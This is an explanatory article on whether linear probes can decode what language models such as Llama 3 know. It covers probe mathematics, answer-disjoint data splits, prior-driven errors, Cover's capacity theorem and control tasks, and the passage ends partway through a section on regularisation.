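# Whether linear probes can reliably decode what a generative language model knows

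## Linear probes, knowledge and the two ways of splitting the data

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. To probe a language model, researchers usually run it on many questions, record its activations, and train the probe to predict the right answers from those activations alone. If the probe does well on questions outside its training data, researchers often conclude that the model knows the answers, sometimes even where the model's own replies are wrong. How far that conclusion holds depends on what "knows" means and which questions the probe was trained on. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Meta's language model Llama 3. The probes did well under one way of dividing the data and fell to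 zero accuracy under another.

### Tokens, activations and the unembedding

A generative language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a token averages about 3.94 characters in a sample of English text. The model represents each token of the prompt as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The version with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, and each token's vector holds 4,096 numbers at every layer. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation, which many papers also call a hidden state. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore gives 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. A probe usually gets only a small part of these. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, fixed one token position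 and one layer for each probing experiment.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the activation at each layer as the previous layer's activation plus two updates. One update comes from attention, which moves information between token positions, so the activation at the last token can carry information about the whole prompt. The other comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Because each layer adds to the activation without erasing what was there, an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can pick these up as easily as anything else.

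After the last layer the model has to get from 4,096 numbers to a choice among 128,000 tokens. It does this with the unembedding, a matrix that has one row of 4,096 weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying each number in the final activation by the matching weight in a row, and adding up the products, gives that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

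pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a token that scores 2 points more than another is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

### What a linear probe is

A linear probe is much the same device as the unembedding, with a shorter list of answers and with weights that a researcher has trained for the purpose. Its formula is

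g(z) = softmax(Wz + b)

where z is an activation, W is a matrix with one row per possible answer, and b holds one constant per answer. For a probe that counts letters up to 100, W has 100 rows of 4,096 weights, which makes 409,600 weights and another 100 constants. The probe is linear because each answer's score is just a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. In geometrical terms, each row of W is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and an answer's score rises as the activation extends further along its direction.

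The softmax is the probe's head, the part that turns linear scores into an answer. Other heads are possible. To predict a quantity, such as a year, researchers can drop the softmax, give W a single row, and use the number Wz + b as the prediction. The probe is then a linear regression.

Training a softmax probe means choosing W and b to make the cross-entropy loss small. The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average loss over all training examples. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is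 better than those near it but not the best overall.

Training the probe changes only W and b. The language model stays frozen and would produce exactly the same text without the probe. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison is apt in that the probe leaves the model unchanged, but it is a little generous to the probe, which, unlike a thermometer, has 400,000 parameters trained to give the expected readings.

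For that reason nobody should judge a probe by its score on its own training examples. *Cross-validation*, from the user guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, points out that any model that just repeated the labels it had already seen would score perfectly and still predict nothing useful about new data. Researchers therefore set some examples aside, train on the rest, and report accuracy on the held-out part, the validation set. Alain and Bengio also preferred the validation loss to the training loss, and they warned that a probe with too many input features could overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless.

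### Where probing came from

Alain and Bengio, who gave linear probes their name, worked on images. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw input got 99% of validation images wrong. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block of layers. This regularity surprised Alain and Bengio because the network's training objective does not require the middle layers to make the classes linearly separable.

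Language researchers had started a little earlier. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces probing to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. In 2016 Shi and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of a translation system to find out how much syntax the system had learned without having any built in. Neuroscience offered a model for this work. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that neuroscientists train classifiers on recorded brain activity, then use them to work out from new recordings what a subject was seeing or doing.

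Most of these linguistic probes predicted properties with a short, fixed list of values. A noun is singular or plural, for example, and a tagging scheme has a few dozen parts of speech at most. Any reasonable training set contains many examples of each value, so researchers had little reason to ask how a probe would handle a value it wasn't trained on. This becomes important when the probe has to predict the answer to an open-ended question, which may be any number, name or word.

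### Three claims in the word "knows"

Suppose a user gives a model a row of 43 m's and asks how many letters there are. "The model knows that the answer is 43" might mean that the information is present in the activations, that a linear map can extract it from them, or that the model uses it when it answers. People easily confuse these three claims, and each needs quite different evidence.

Presence is a surprisingly weak claim. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define it through mutual information:

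I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a property T before one looks at the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They then prove that the vectors in BERT, an older language model, contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. Processing a sentence cannot create information about it. Processing does not destroy information either, as long as no two sentences produce identical vectors, because one could in principle work backwards from the vectors to the sentence. This is a mild assumption.

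For the row of m's, this means that the number 43 is in the activations more or less automatically, because it is in the prompt. The same holds for a question about a capital city. The question determines the answer in the mathematical sense, even for a reader who has never heard of the country. So if "knows" means only that the information is there, a model knows the answer to every question that has a definite one, and the word no longer distinguishes what a model knows from what it doesn't. Pimentel and colleagues recognize this problem and call for a proper definition of how easy a property is to extract.

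Linear readability is one such definition. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion beside an image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains more information than the picture, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to run. A linear probe succeeds only if weighted sums are enough to separate the answers, so its success is evidence about the form of the information as well as its presence. The form matters because the model's attention heads, MLPs and unembedding also begin with weighted sums, which they compute by multiplying the activation by a matrix. In principle, they could therefore pick up the information that a linear probe can find.

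Researchers disagree about whether probes should be simple. Pimentel and colleagues argue for always using the most accurate probe one can build, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the mutual information. That seems right for measuring whether information is present, but much less convincing for learning what form it takes, since a powerful enough probe could do the counting itself. Restricting probes to linear maps also has a drawback, because when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in another form. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" as an inappropriate conclusion to draw from low probe accuracy.

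The claim that the model uses the information is the strongest of the three, and a probe's accuracy cannot establish it. Belinkov stresses that the model and the probe are trained separately. The probe's score describes the activations, and the procedure doesn't test whether the model's output depends on what the probe found. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that is available in a representation and information that has a causal role.

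A linear probe can decode the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model had to pick one value from about 50 candidates and picked the wrong one. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct value with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance.

A probe and the unembedding can read the same activation along different directions, so two answers may lie far apart along the probe's direction but close together along the one that determines the model's output. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, through training and found that its activations encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before its output reflected it. To show that a model uses the information a probe decodes, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing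 that information from the activation and checking whether the output changes.

### Random and answer-disjoint splits

Even the middle claim, that a linear map can read out the answer, depends on how the researcher chose the validation set. In the counting task, for example, the data might contain ten prompts of each length from 1 to 100, with a different letter in each of the ten, such as 43 m's, 43 k's and 43 t's.

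If a random split sends a fifth of the prompts to validation, the probability that all ten prompts with the answer 43 land there is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. So when the row of 43 m's is in the validation set, the probe has almost certainly been trained on prompts with the same answer but other letters. Training has adjusted one row of W to give high scores to the activations from those prompts. To get the m's right, the probe only needs their activation to resemble those activations more than the ones for 42 or 44.

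In an answer-disjoint split, the researcher divides the answers between training and validation, and each prompt goes with its answer. If 43 goes to validation, all ten 43-letter prompts go with it, so the probe can't have learned anything about particular prompts of that length during training. Zhang and colleagues adopted this split mainly for a different method, fine-tuning, in which they adjusted the language model itself. They reasoned that if a system correctly answers 43 when no training example had that answer, it must be drawing on something the original model already represented about sequences of that length.

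A high score on a random split therefore shows that a linear map can match new prompts to answers it saw in training. A high score on an answer-disjoint split would show that the map extends to answers outside its training, which is much closer to what people mean by decoding a model's knowledge. A low score on the answer-disjoint split is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the activations or the probe. Researchers can also hold out other things, such as the people and places that the questions are about.

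Zhang and colleagues call their answer-disjoint split "stratified", which in standard usage means nearly the opposite. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *StratifiedKFold*, a tool that divides data into several parts for repeated testing, preserves the percentage of examples in each class, so that every answer appears on both sides of the split. In the documentation's example, with 45 examples of one class and 5 of another, a plain division into three leaves two of the three validation sets with no examples of the rare class, while the stratified version gives them two, two and one.

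Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) stratified their data in this ordinary sense in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*. They labelled 5,088 tokens from the opening chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or other. Only 25 tokens concerned causality, and stratifying put 17 of them in the training set and 8 in the test set. They argue that the evaluation would be meaningless if either set lacked a category. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately removed the category of every validation answer from the training set.

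Repeating the Llama 3 experiment with the "stratify" option in standard software would therefore guarantee the overlap that Zhang and colleagues set out to prevent. The closest tool to theirs is scikit-learn's GroupKFold, which is meant for cases such as medical data with several samples per patient, where no patient should appear in both the training and test sets. Using the answer as the group label, instead of the patient, produces an answer-disjoint split.

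## The Llama 3 experiment in which probe accuracy fell to zero

Zhang and colleagues turned to probing to explain an odd kind of mistake. They gave the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B the word "jogjefm", written in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Here the shift was one place. Llama 3 decoded the word one letter at a time, correctly writing i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then gave the answer as "infield".

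Those letters spell "infidel". The correct answer begins with the token "inf", but Llama 3 generated the more probable token "in", followed by "field".

The other two tasks were counting identical letters in a row and forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words. For example, the list "clotted outcast maestro parrots outlast subzero ennoble" gives COMPOSE. On all three tasks, Llama 3 did better when the right answer was common in ordinary text. The effect was strongest in counting. Zhang and colleagues spread the lengths evenly from 1 to 100, but Llama 3 never gave most of those numbers as an answer. It was highly accurate on common numbers, such as multiples of ten, and scored 0% on most other lengths.

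Zhang and colleagues call these tasks prior-dominated. The prior is the probability a model gives to an answer before taking the question into account. In these tasks, it biases the model towards common answers, even though each question has only one correct answer.

### Why common answers are easier

The explanation comes from earlier work by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, published in October 2024. They start from Bayes' rule, which for a fixed question says that

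P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second is the prior. In a cipher only one answer fits, so the likelihood of every other answer should be zero and the prior should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that sharp. Suppose a model rates "infidel" as ten times as good a fit as "infield", but "infield" as twenty times as common. The product of the two factors will then favor "infield" by two to one.

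McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks and found the predicted effect in most of them. In a cipher with a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable. When GPT-4 counted words, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the right number was in text (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with how large it was (0.70). Frequency was the better predictor of counting accuracy for every model except the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, though the smaller version clearly favored multiples of ten.

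Small numbers are both more common and easier to count to, so the two explanations are hard to separate. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a longer version of the same work, controls for size by comparing numbers that are at least twice as frequent in text as some close neighbor with the numbers one and two places to either side. Both groups have the same average size, but the GPT models were still much more accurate on the frequent numbers.

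The same version includes sentences in which the researchers replaced one word with an unlikely one of similar spelling. When GPT-4 decoded a message about the need to "collaborate with otters", it wrote "others". On these altered sentences, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

Training a model to reason at length before it answers reduces the problem but does not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model of that kind. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

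### Did the model compute the answer first?

A model could give a common wrong answer in two ways. It might work out the right answer but then give a more common one instead, or it might have only a vague idea of the answer and fill the gap with something common. Zhang and colleagues suspected the first. The Bayesian argument is compatible with both, because the prior has the most influence where the likelihood is least certain. When given a message in a rarely used cipher, with a shift of ten, GPT-4 once answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be". It had fallen back on its prior, and nothing suggests it had decoded the message first.

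There is good evidence that models decoding ciphers sometimes abandon an answer they have worked out. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time, then compared the letters it wrote with its final answer. With a shift of four and improbable answers, such as "xcbrouw", GPT-4 got every letter right in 21 of 100 cases but gave a wrong final answer in 14 of those 21. With common words, it got every letter right in 26 cases and gave a wrong final answer in only 7 of them. GPT-4's prior toward common words could also help. In 34 cases where the answer was a common word, it made a mistake in the letters but still finished with the right word.

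This is the "infidel" error repeated many times, and it shows that GPT-4 had the correct letters available when it answered, because it had just written them down. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without any steps. Zhang and colleagues also had Llama 3 decode letter by letter. Llama 3 therefore "knows" rather little when it answers a cipher question, since the seven letters are already written out and it only needs to join them.

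Counting leaves no such written record. A model that answered 40 for every row of roughly 40 letters would score 100% on rows of exactly 40 and 0% on rows of 39 or 41, without being able to tell the three lengths apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem too generous in taking Llama 3's success on common numbers as a sign that it can count at least some sequences.

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to find out where in the model the prior has its influence. This method multiplies the activation at an intermediate layer by the unembedding, as if that layer were the last, to see which tokens it would favor. It isn't trained, so it can't memorize anything. They measured the prior by prompting Llama 3 to guess the answer to each cipher question before giving it the coded word. They then checked, at each layer and for each question, whether the tokens that scored high in that guess also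 scored high when Llama 3 had the coded word.

Most layers had a significant positive correlation with the prior on either practically every question or practically none. Zhang and colleagues inferred that it might be possible to separate the model's knowledge of the true answer from its prior. That may be so, but the test is quite sensitive. In a ranking of 10,000 words, the size of their example, a correlation of just 0.02 is statistically significant. Also, a layer that doesn't correlate with the prior doesn't necessarily contain the right answer.

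### The two probes

Probing was the more direct way to look for the right answer. Zhang and colleagues say they arbitrarily chose the token position and layer for each probe.

For counting they could use an ordinary softmax probe. Words are more awkward. A softmax over Llama 3's whole vocabulary would need as many weights as the unembedding, about 524 million, and most tokens would never be the right answer to any training question. So for words they placed a trained layer between the activation and Llama 3's own unembedding:

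h = ReLU(Az + c)

scores = Uh

Here z is the activation, A and c are the weights and constants that training adjusts, and U is the unembedding. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. To answer the "infidel" question, the trained layer has to turn z into a vector h for which U gives the token "inf" the highest score.

This probe is not strictly linear, because it includes a ReLU. If A maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers, it has 16.8 million weights, about 40 times as many as the counting probe.

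The word probe could in principle predict a token that was never a correct answer in training, because U already has a row for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax probe cannot learn to do this, since no training example raises the score of an answer that is missing from the training set.

### The result

Zhang and colleagues report that probing improved performance significantly with a random split. With the answer-disjoint split, however, validation accuracy started at chance and fell steadily to 0% during training.

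Accuracy fell only slightly during training. A probe guessing among 100 numbers is right 1% of the time, and one guessing among thousands of tokens is right far less often. The difference between the two splits is much larger. The direction of the fall is still informative, because training normally improves a probe's answers to new questions, at least at first, whereas here every stage of training took the probe further from the held-out answers.

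Zhang and colleagues concluded that probing on tasks like these, where the model has to produce a word or number rather than choose from a short list of options, "does not reliably decode knowledge from the model" and is subject to memorization within the probe.

The published evidence for this is thin. The paper describes the result in a few sentences, with no table of probe accuracies and no training curves, so readers can't tell whether the probes scored 50% or 95% on the random split. It also doesn't specify which layers and token positions the probes used, or how many examples. The result comes from a single model.

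The missing details hardly matter for counting, because a softmax probe would score zero on unseen answers with any model and any layer. They matter much more for the two word tasks, where the probe could have succeeded but didn't. The probe had 16.8 million weights and perhaps a few thousand training words, so it could easily have fitted each word separately. A different layer, a smaller probe or more training words might have given a different result.

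### What worked on the same split

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the answers out of Llama 3 in other ways, and for these they did publish the scores. If probing had been the only experiment, the zeros might suggest that Llama 3 lacked the answers.

One way was fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lightweight method that freezes the original weight matrices and adds a small trained correction to each. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, so at the rank of 8 they chose, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix needs only 65,536 trainable numbers. They applied LoRA to the attention and MLP parts of the model, either in every layer or in one layer at a time, and trained for 50 passes over 2,000 to 8,000 examples.

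The other way, which involved no training, was to add the line "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the end of the question. For ciphers, "prior knowledge" became "prior knowledge on the output".

The table gives validation accuracy with standard errors. The fine-tuning scores all come from the answer-disjoint split.

| Method | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 11.5% ± 1.4 | 31.9% ± 1.0 | 12.8% ± 1.1 |
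| Added line in the prompt | 49.2% ± 2.2 | 34.5% ± 1.1 | 46.3% ± 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 37.5% ± 2.1 | 99.2% ± 0.2 | 97.5% ± 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning, best single layer | 72.3% ± 2.0 | 99.4% ± 0.2 | 99.9% ± 0.1 |

If these are ordinary standard errors for a proportion, the validation sets held roughly 500 counting questions, 2,000 ciphers and 1,000 acronyms, which is plenty to detect differences of this size. The counting figures are probably less certain than they look, because the 500 questions cover at most 100 lengths and so are not independent.

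Fine-tuning almost solved the two word tasks. A fine-tuned model that answers "infidel" without having had "inf" as a training target must be assembling the word from its letters, because a lookup table from questions to answers could not produce it. Counting improved less, and it is the only task where fine-tuning every layer did much worse than fine-tuning one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a model with more weights to adjust can fit the training examples in ways that don't carry over to new answers. The best single layers to fine-tune were early ones.

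Those single-layer scores come from the best layer for each task, and picking the highest of 32 noisy scores inflates the result. With a standard error of 2 points, though, this would add only about 4 points, and the gap on counting is 35. The comparison with probing is a bigger concern, because fine-tuning was scored at its best layer and the probes at an arbitrary one.

The pattern of counting errors also changed. Before fine-tuning, accuracy spiked at multiples of ten. Afterwards the spikes disappeared and accuracy declined as the rows got longer, which is what one would expect of a system that is actually counting and sometimes makes mistakes.

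The result from adding a line to the prompt is in some ways more persuasive. The line contains no information about any answer and changes none of the model's weights, yet it quadrupled accuracy on counting and more than tripled it on acronyms. On counting, it even beat fine-tuning the whole model. So the original Llama 3 could answer many questions that it normally got wrong. It is less clear that the line worked by weakening the prior. It may also have led Llama 3 to approach the task differently, for example by listing the letters before giving a total. Comparing it with another added line, such as a request to be careful, would have helped rule this out. On ciphers, the gain was only 2.6 points, less than twice its standard error, so the line may have had no real effect.

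### Comparison tasks and failed steering

Fine-tuning might have improved the scores just by teaching Llama 3 three new skills. To test this, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned it on two tasks where they expected the prior to have little influence. One was multiplying two three-digit numbers, and the other was counting in reverse, which meant writing out a letter a given number of times. The correct answers, such as 368328 or "c c c c c c c", are nearly all rare in ordinary text, so the prior hardly favors one over another.

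Accuracy rose on these tasks too, but by significantly less. Zhang and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on an answer-disjoint split can teach a model something about how to do a task. They attribute the extra gain on counting, ciphers and acronyms to removing the prior's influence.

The comparison partly supports them, but the tasks differ in more than their priors. Long multiplication takes many dependent steps, and a few thousand examples may not be enough to improve it much, while taking the first letter of each word is very simple. One would expect a larger gain on acronyms even if the prior played no part. A fairer comparison would keep the task the same and vary how common the answers are, as the earlier studies of GPT-4 did.

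Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the prior directly by changing activations while the model was running. They used a method from *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), which identifies a single direction in a model's activations that governs whether the model answers from the text it is given or from what it learned in training. Moving the activations along such a direction worked well in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models when the text contradicted a known fact, for instance by giving London as the capital of France. But it lowered accuracy on counting from 11.5% to 9.5% and on acronyms from 12.8% to 3.9%. One possible reason is that "prior" means something else here. The model prefers 40 to 43 because 40 turns up more often, not because it remembers a fact, as it does when it prefers Paris to London.

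A second method removed from the activations the direction that corresponds to how frequent each token is in general text. Acronym accuracy fell to 6.7%, but counting accuracy rose to 19.8%. Zhang and colleagues list this method among their failed techniques, which is fair for acronyms and as a general remedy. But the 8-point gain on counting is several times its standard error, which suggests that token frequency is part of the problem on that task.

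Zhang and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 encodes the information needed to solve the tasks, that the prior steers its answers away from that information, and that probing "cannot test the model's understanding on a stratified validation setup". Their evidence for the first claim comes from prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting adds words and fine-tuning alters weights, so both change the activations. The success of these methods shows that Llama 3 can produce the right answers with little help, but it cannot show whether the activations given to the probes already encoded those answers linearly.

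## How a linear probe memorises its training data

A probe can do well on a random split just by memorising its training data. To do so, it must have enough capacity to store labels that follow no rule, and the validation examples must resemble training examples closely enough for the stored labels to fit them too. Linear probes on language models usually have more than enough capacity, and a random split often puts similar examples in both sets.

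### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

Suppose a probe has only two possible answers. It computes one weighted sum for each activation and gives one answer if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. In geometrical terms, it divides the space of activations with a flat surface. N examples have 2ᴺ possible labelings, and the probe's capacity depends on how many of them a flat surface can produce. A theorem named after Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965, gives the number for a classifier with D adjustable weights:

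C(N, D) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to D − 1

Here (N − 1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of N − 1, which is zero if k is larger than N − 1. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any D or fewer of them are linearly independent, and that the surface passes through the origin. A probe with a constant term can shift its surface away from the origin, and the constant counts as one more weight.

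*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If some surface that produces a given labeling of the first N points can also pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labeling extends to two new ones. Otherwise the new point can only go on one side, and the old labeling extends to one. Forcing the surface through the new point uses up one dimension, so C(N, D − 1) of the old labelings extend to two. Hence C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1). Repeating this step back to a single point, which can have either label, gives the formula.

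With D = 3, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8 labelings for three points, which is all of them. For six points it gives 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of the 64 possible labelings, and for ten points it gives 92 of 1,024. In general, a linear classifier with D weights can produce every labeling of up to D points and exactly half the labelings of 2D points. Cover therefore put its capacity at two patterns per weight in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964).

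The fraction of two-class labelings of N examples that a probe with D weights can fit equals the probability of getting at most D − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When D is large, this fraction drops from nearly one to nearly zero over a narrow range of N. A probe on Llama 3's 4,096-number activations has 4,097 weights, including the constant. It can fit every labeling of 4,097 examples, over 98% of the labelings of 8,000, half of those of 8,194 and about 1% of those of 8,400. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 to 8,000 examples for fine-tuning. If they trained their probes on as many, a probe of this kind could have fitted almost any two-class labels, even random ones.

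A softmax probe with 100 answers can fit any assignment of those answers to its training examples if there are at most 4,096 examples and their activations are linearly independent. Cover's formula doesn't apply to this probe, but simple algebra shows why the fit is possible. For each row of W, a researcher can choose any score for every example and solve for the weights that produce those scores. Every example can therefore have a score of 1 for its assigned answer and 0 for the others.

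Real activations may not be in general position. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that points drawn from a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction are in general position with probability one, but a language model's activations have more structure. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that fewer labelings are separable when points are not in general position. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found that a handful of directions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. In Llama the compression was more gradual. The remaining directions still count in Cover's theorem, however small the variation along them, but a probe needs very large weights to use them.

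Linear probes can memorise arbitrary labels in practice. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes to tell 24 prompts on politically sensitive subjects in China, such as Tiananmen Square, from 24 matched controls. In all nine models, the probes separated the two groups perfectly at every layer. Frank then shuffled the labels 200 times, retraining the probe each time, on one of the models, Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers. From the third layer onward, the probe fitted the shuffled labels perfectly too.

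### From a perfect fit to a good validation score

Fitting the training set doesn't guarantee a good validation score. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some surfaces that fit the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the other class. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and are in general position, every new point is ambiguous when there are no more than 4,096 training examples. Even with four training examples per dimension, about a third of new points are ambiguous under Cover's formula when the labels are random.

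Yet probes do predict new examples, so something else must be choosing among the surfaces. Cover acknowledged that the calculation left out two things: patterns of the same category tend to bunch together, and training procedures tend to place the surface midway between the categories. Both matter a great deal for probes. If training starts with all weights at zero, or if it includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, the finished weights are a combination of the training activations:

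w = Σᵢ αᵢ zᵢ

and so the score of a new activation z is

w · z = Σᵢ αᵢ (zᵢ · z)

The product zᵢ · z is large when z points in nearly the same direction as the training activation zᵢ. The probe adds up these products, weighted by α, so the training examples most similar to z count most. Suppose there are three training activations of length 1 at right angles to each other, with α values of +1, −1 and +1. A new activation whose products with them are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.7, so the probe gives it the label of the second activation, which it most resembles. The probe does this even if the training labels were assigned at random.

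Memorizing training examples doesn't help a probe on the validation set unless the validation examples resemble training examples with the same labels. In Frank's experiment, probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 50% of the time on held-out prompts, while probes trained on the true labels scored 73% to 100% across eight models. *To See or To Please* (2026) includes a similar check on three models that take images as well as text. With random labels on 1,000 activations, held-out accuracy averaged about 48% and did not exceed 53% at any layer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), accuracy fell sharply on the test data for 426 of the 591 probes that fitted their training data.

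These checks rule out the possibility that a probe could score well on held-out data whatever the labels. They are less useful for detecting memorisation on a random split. In the counting task, what a probe stores about rows of 43 k's and 43 t's can help it label a row of 43 m's, because all three have the same label. If each row gets its own random label, that help disappears, so the check doesn't detect the memorisation. The same happens with paired examples, such as a statement and its negation, when the split separates them. To detect this memorisation, a check has to give the same random label to all examples that share a real label, or at least to every repetition of the same item.

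### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check of this kind in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict the part of speech of each word in a standard collection of parsed English sentences, using 45 tags. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, in about the same proportions as the real ones, and trained probes to predict these tags too. If "dog" was given the tag for prepositions, it counted as a preposition wherever it occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these random assignments, so a probe can only do well by memorising which tag each word received. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

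| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. It made the probe better at memorizing, but there is little sign that it helped the probe find anything more in ELMo. The linear probe was less able to memorize, but it still got 71.2% of the random tags right. The control shows how accurate the probe could be by memorizing alone. It doesn't show that the probe memorized most of the real tags, because a probe that can use a general rule may not need to memorize.

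In a harder task, the probe had to identify the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task instead gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed target, chosen at random from the word itself, the first word of the sentence and the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

The training set had 39,832 sentences, and therefore far more words than an activation has dimensions. By Cover's count, no linear probe could have fitted a separate random tag for every occurrence of every word. But the probe only had to fit one tag per distinct word, because all occurrences of a word had the same tag and, presumably, similar activations. Having more examples than dimensions is therefore less protection against memorisation than it seems. Memorisation depends on how many distinct items the probe has to store, and the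 counting task has only 100.

Control accuracy also has a ceiling, which depends on how the data is split into training and validation sets. A probe can't learn the random tag of a word that never occurred in training, so on those words it can do no better than guessing. If 95% of validation words also occurred in training and the best guess is right 10% of the time, a perfect memorizer scores 95% plus 10% of the remaining 5%, or 95.5%. If researchers put all occurrences of each word on one side of the split, a probe of any size can do no better than guessing. High control accuracy is therefore evidence of overlap between the two sets as well as of the probe's capacity.

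Li and Subramani ran control tasks on 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Linear probes for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense, were over 90% accurate in most languages, with selectivity between 40 and 60 percentage points. Probes for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") were also accurate in the early layers, at 80% to 100% in English, but their selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations explain most of that accuracy. The low selectivity may also be partly due to the task itself. Inflection sorts thousands of words into a few groups, which are much harder to learn when the grouping is random. Dictionary forms group each word with at most a few others, so a probe has to memorise labels for individual words almost as much in the real task as in the control.

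The counting task is an extreme case of this. Suppose researchers scramble the labels, so that every row of 43 letters gets the label 71, every row of 44 gets 12, and so on, using each number once. A softmax probe does not use the order of its labels, so scrambling them only reorders the rows of W. The probe would get the same score as before, and selectivity would be zero no matter how Llama 3 represents length. A high random-split score on counting can show that a linear map distinguishes rows of different lengths, but not that it recovers anything like a number.

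### Which kinds of regularization help

Researchers usually try to prevent memorisation with regularisation, which is any restriction on how freely a probe can fit its training data. A probe with 4,096 dimensions and few training examples almost always needs some. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the activations it studied were often nearly linearly separable, and explains that once a probe has separated the two classes, scaling up all its weights always lowers the loss. If the correct class scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13. Doubling the weights widens the gap to 4 points and lowers the loss to about 0.02. Without regularisation, the weights can therefore keep growing and the loss never reaches a minimum.

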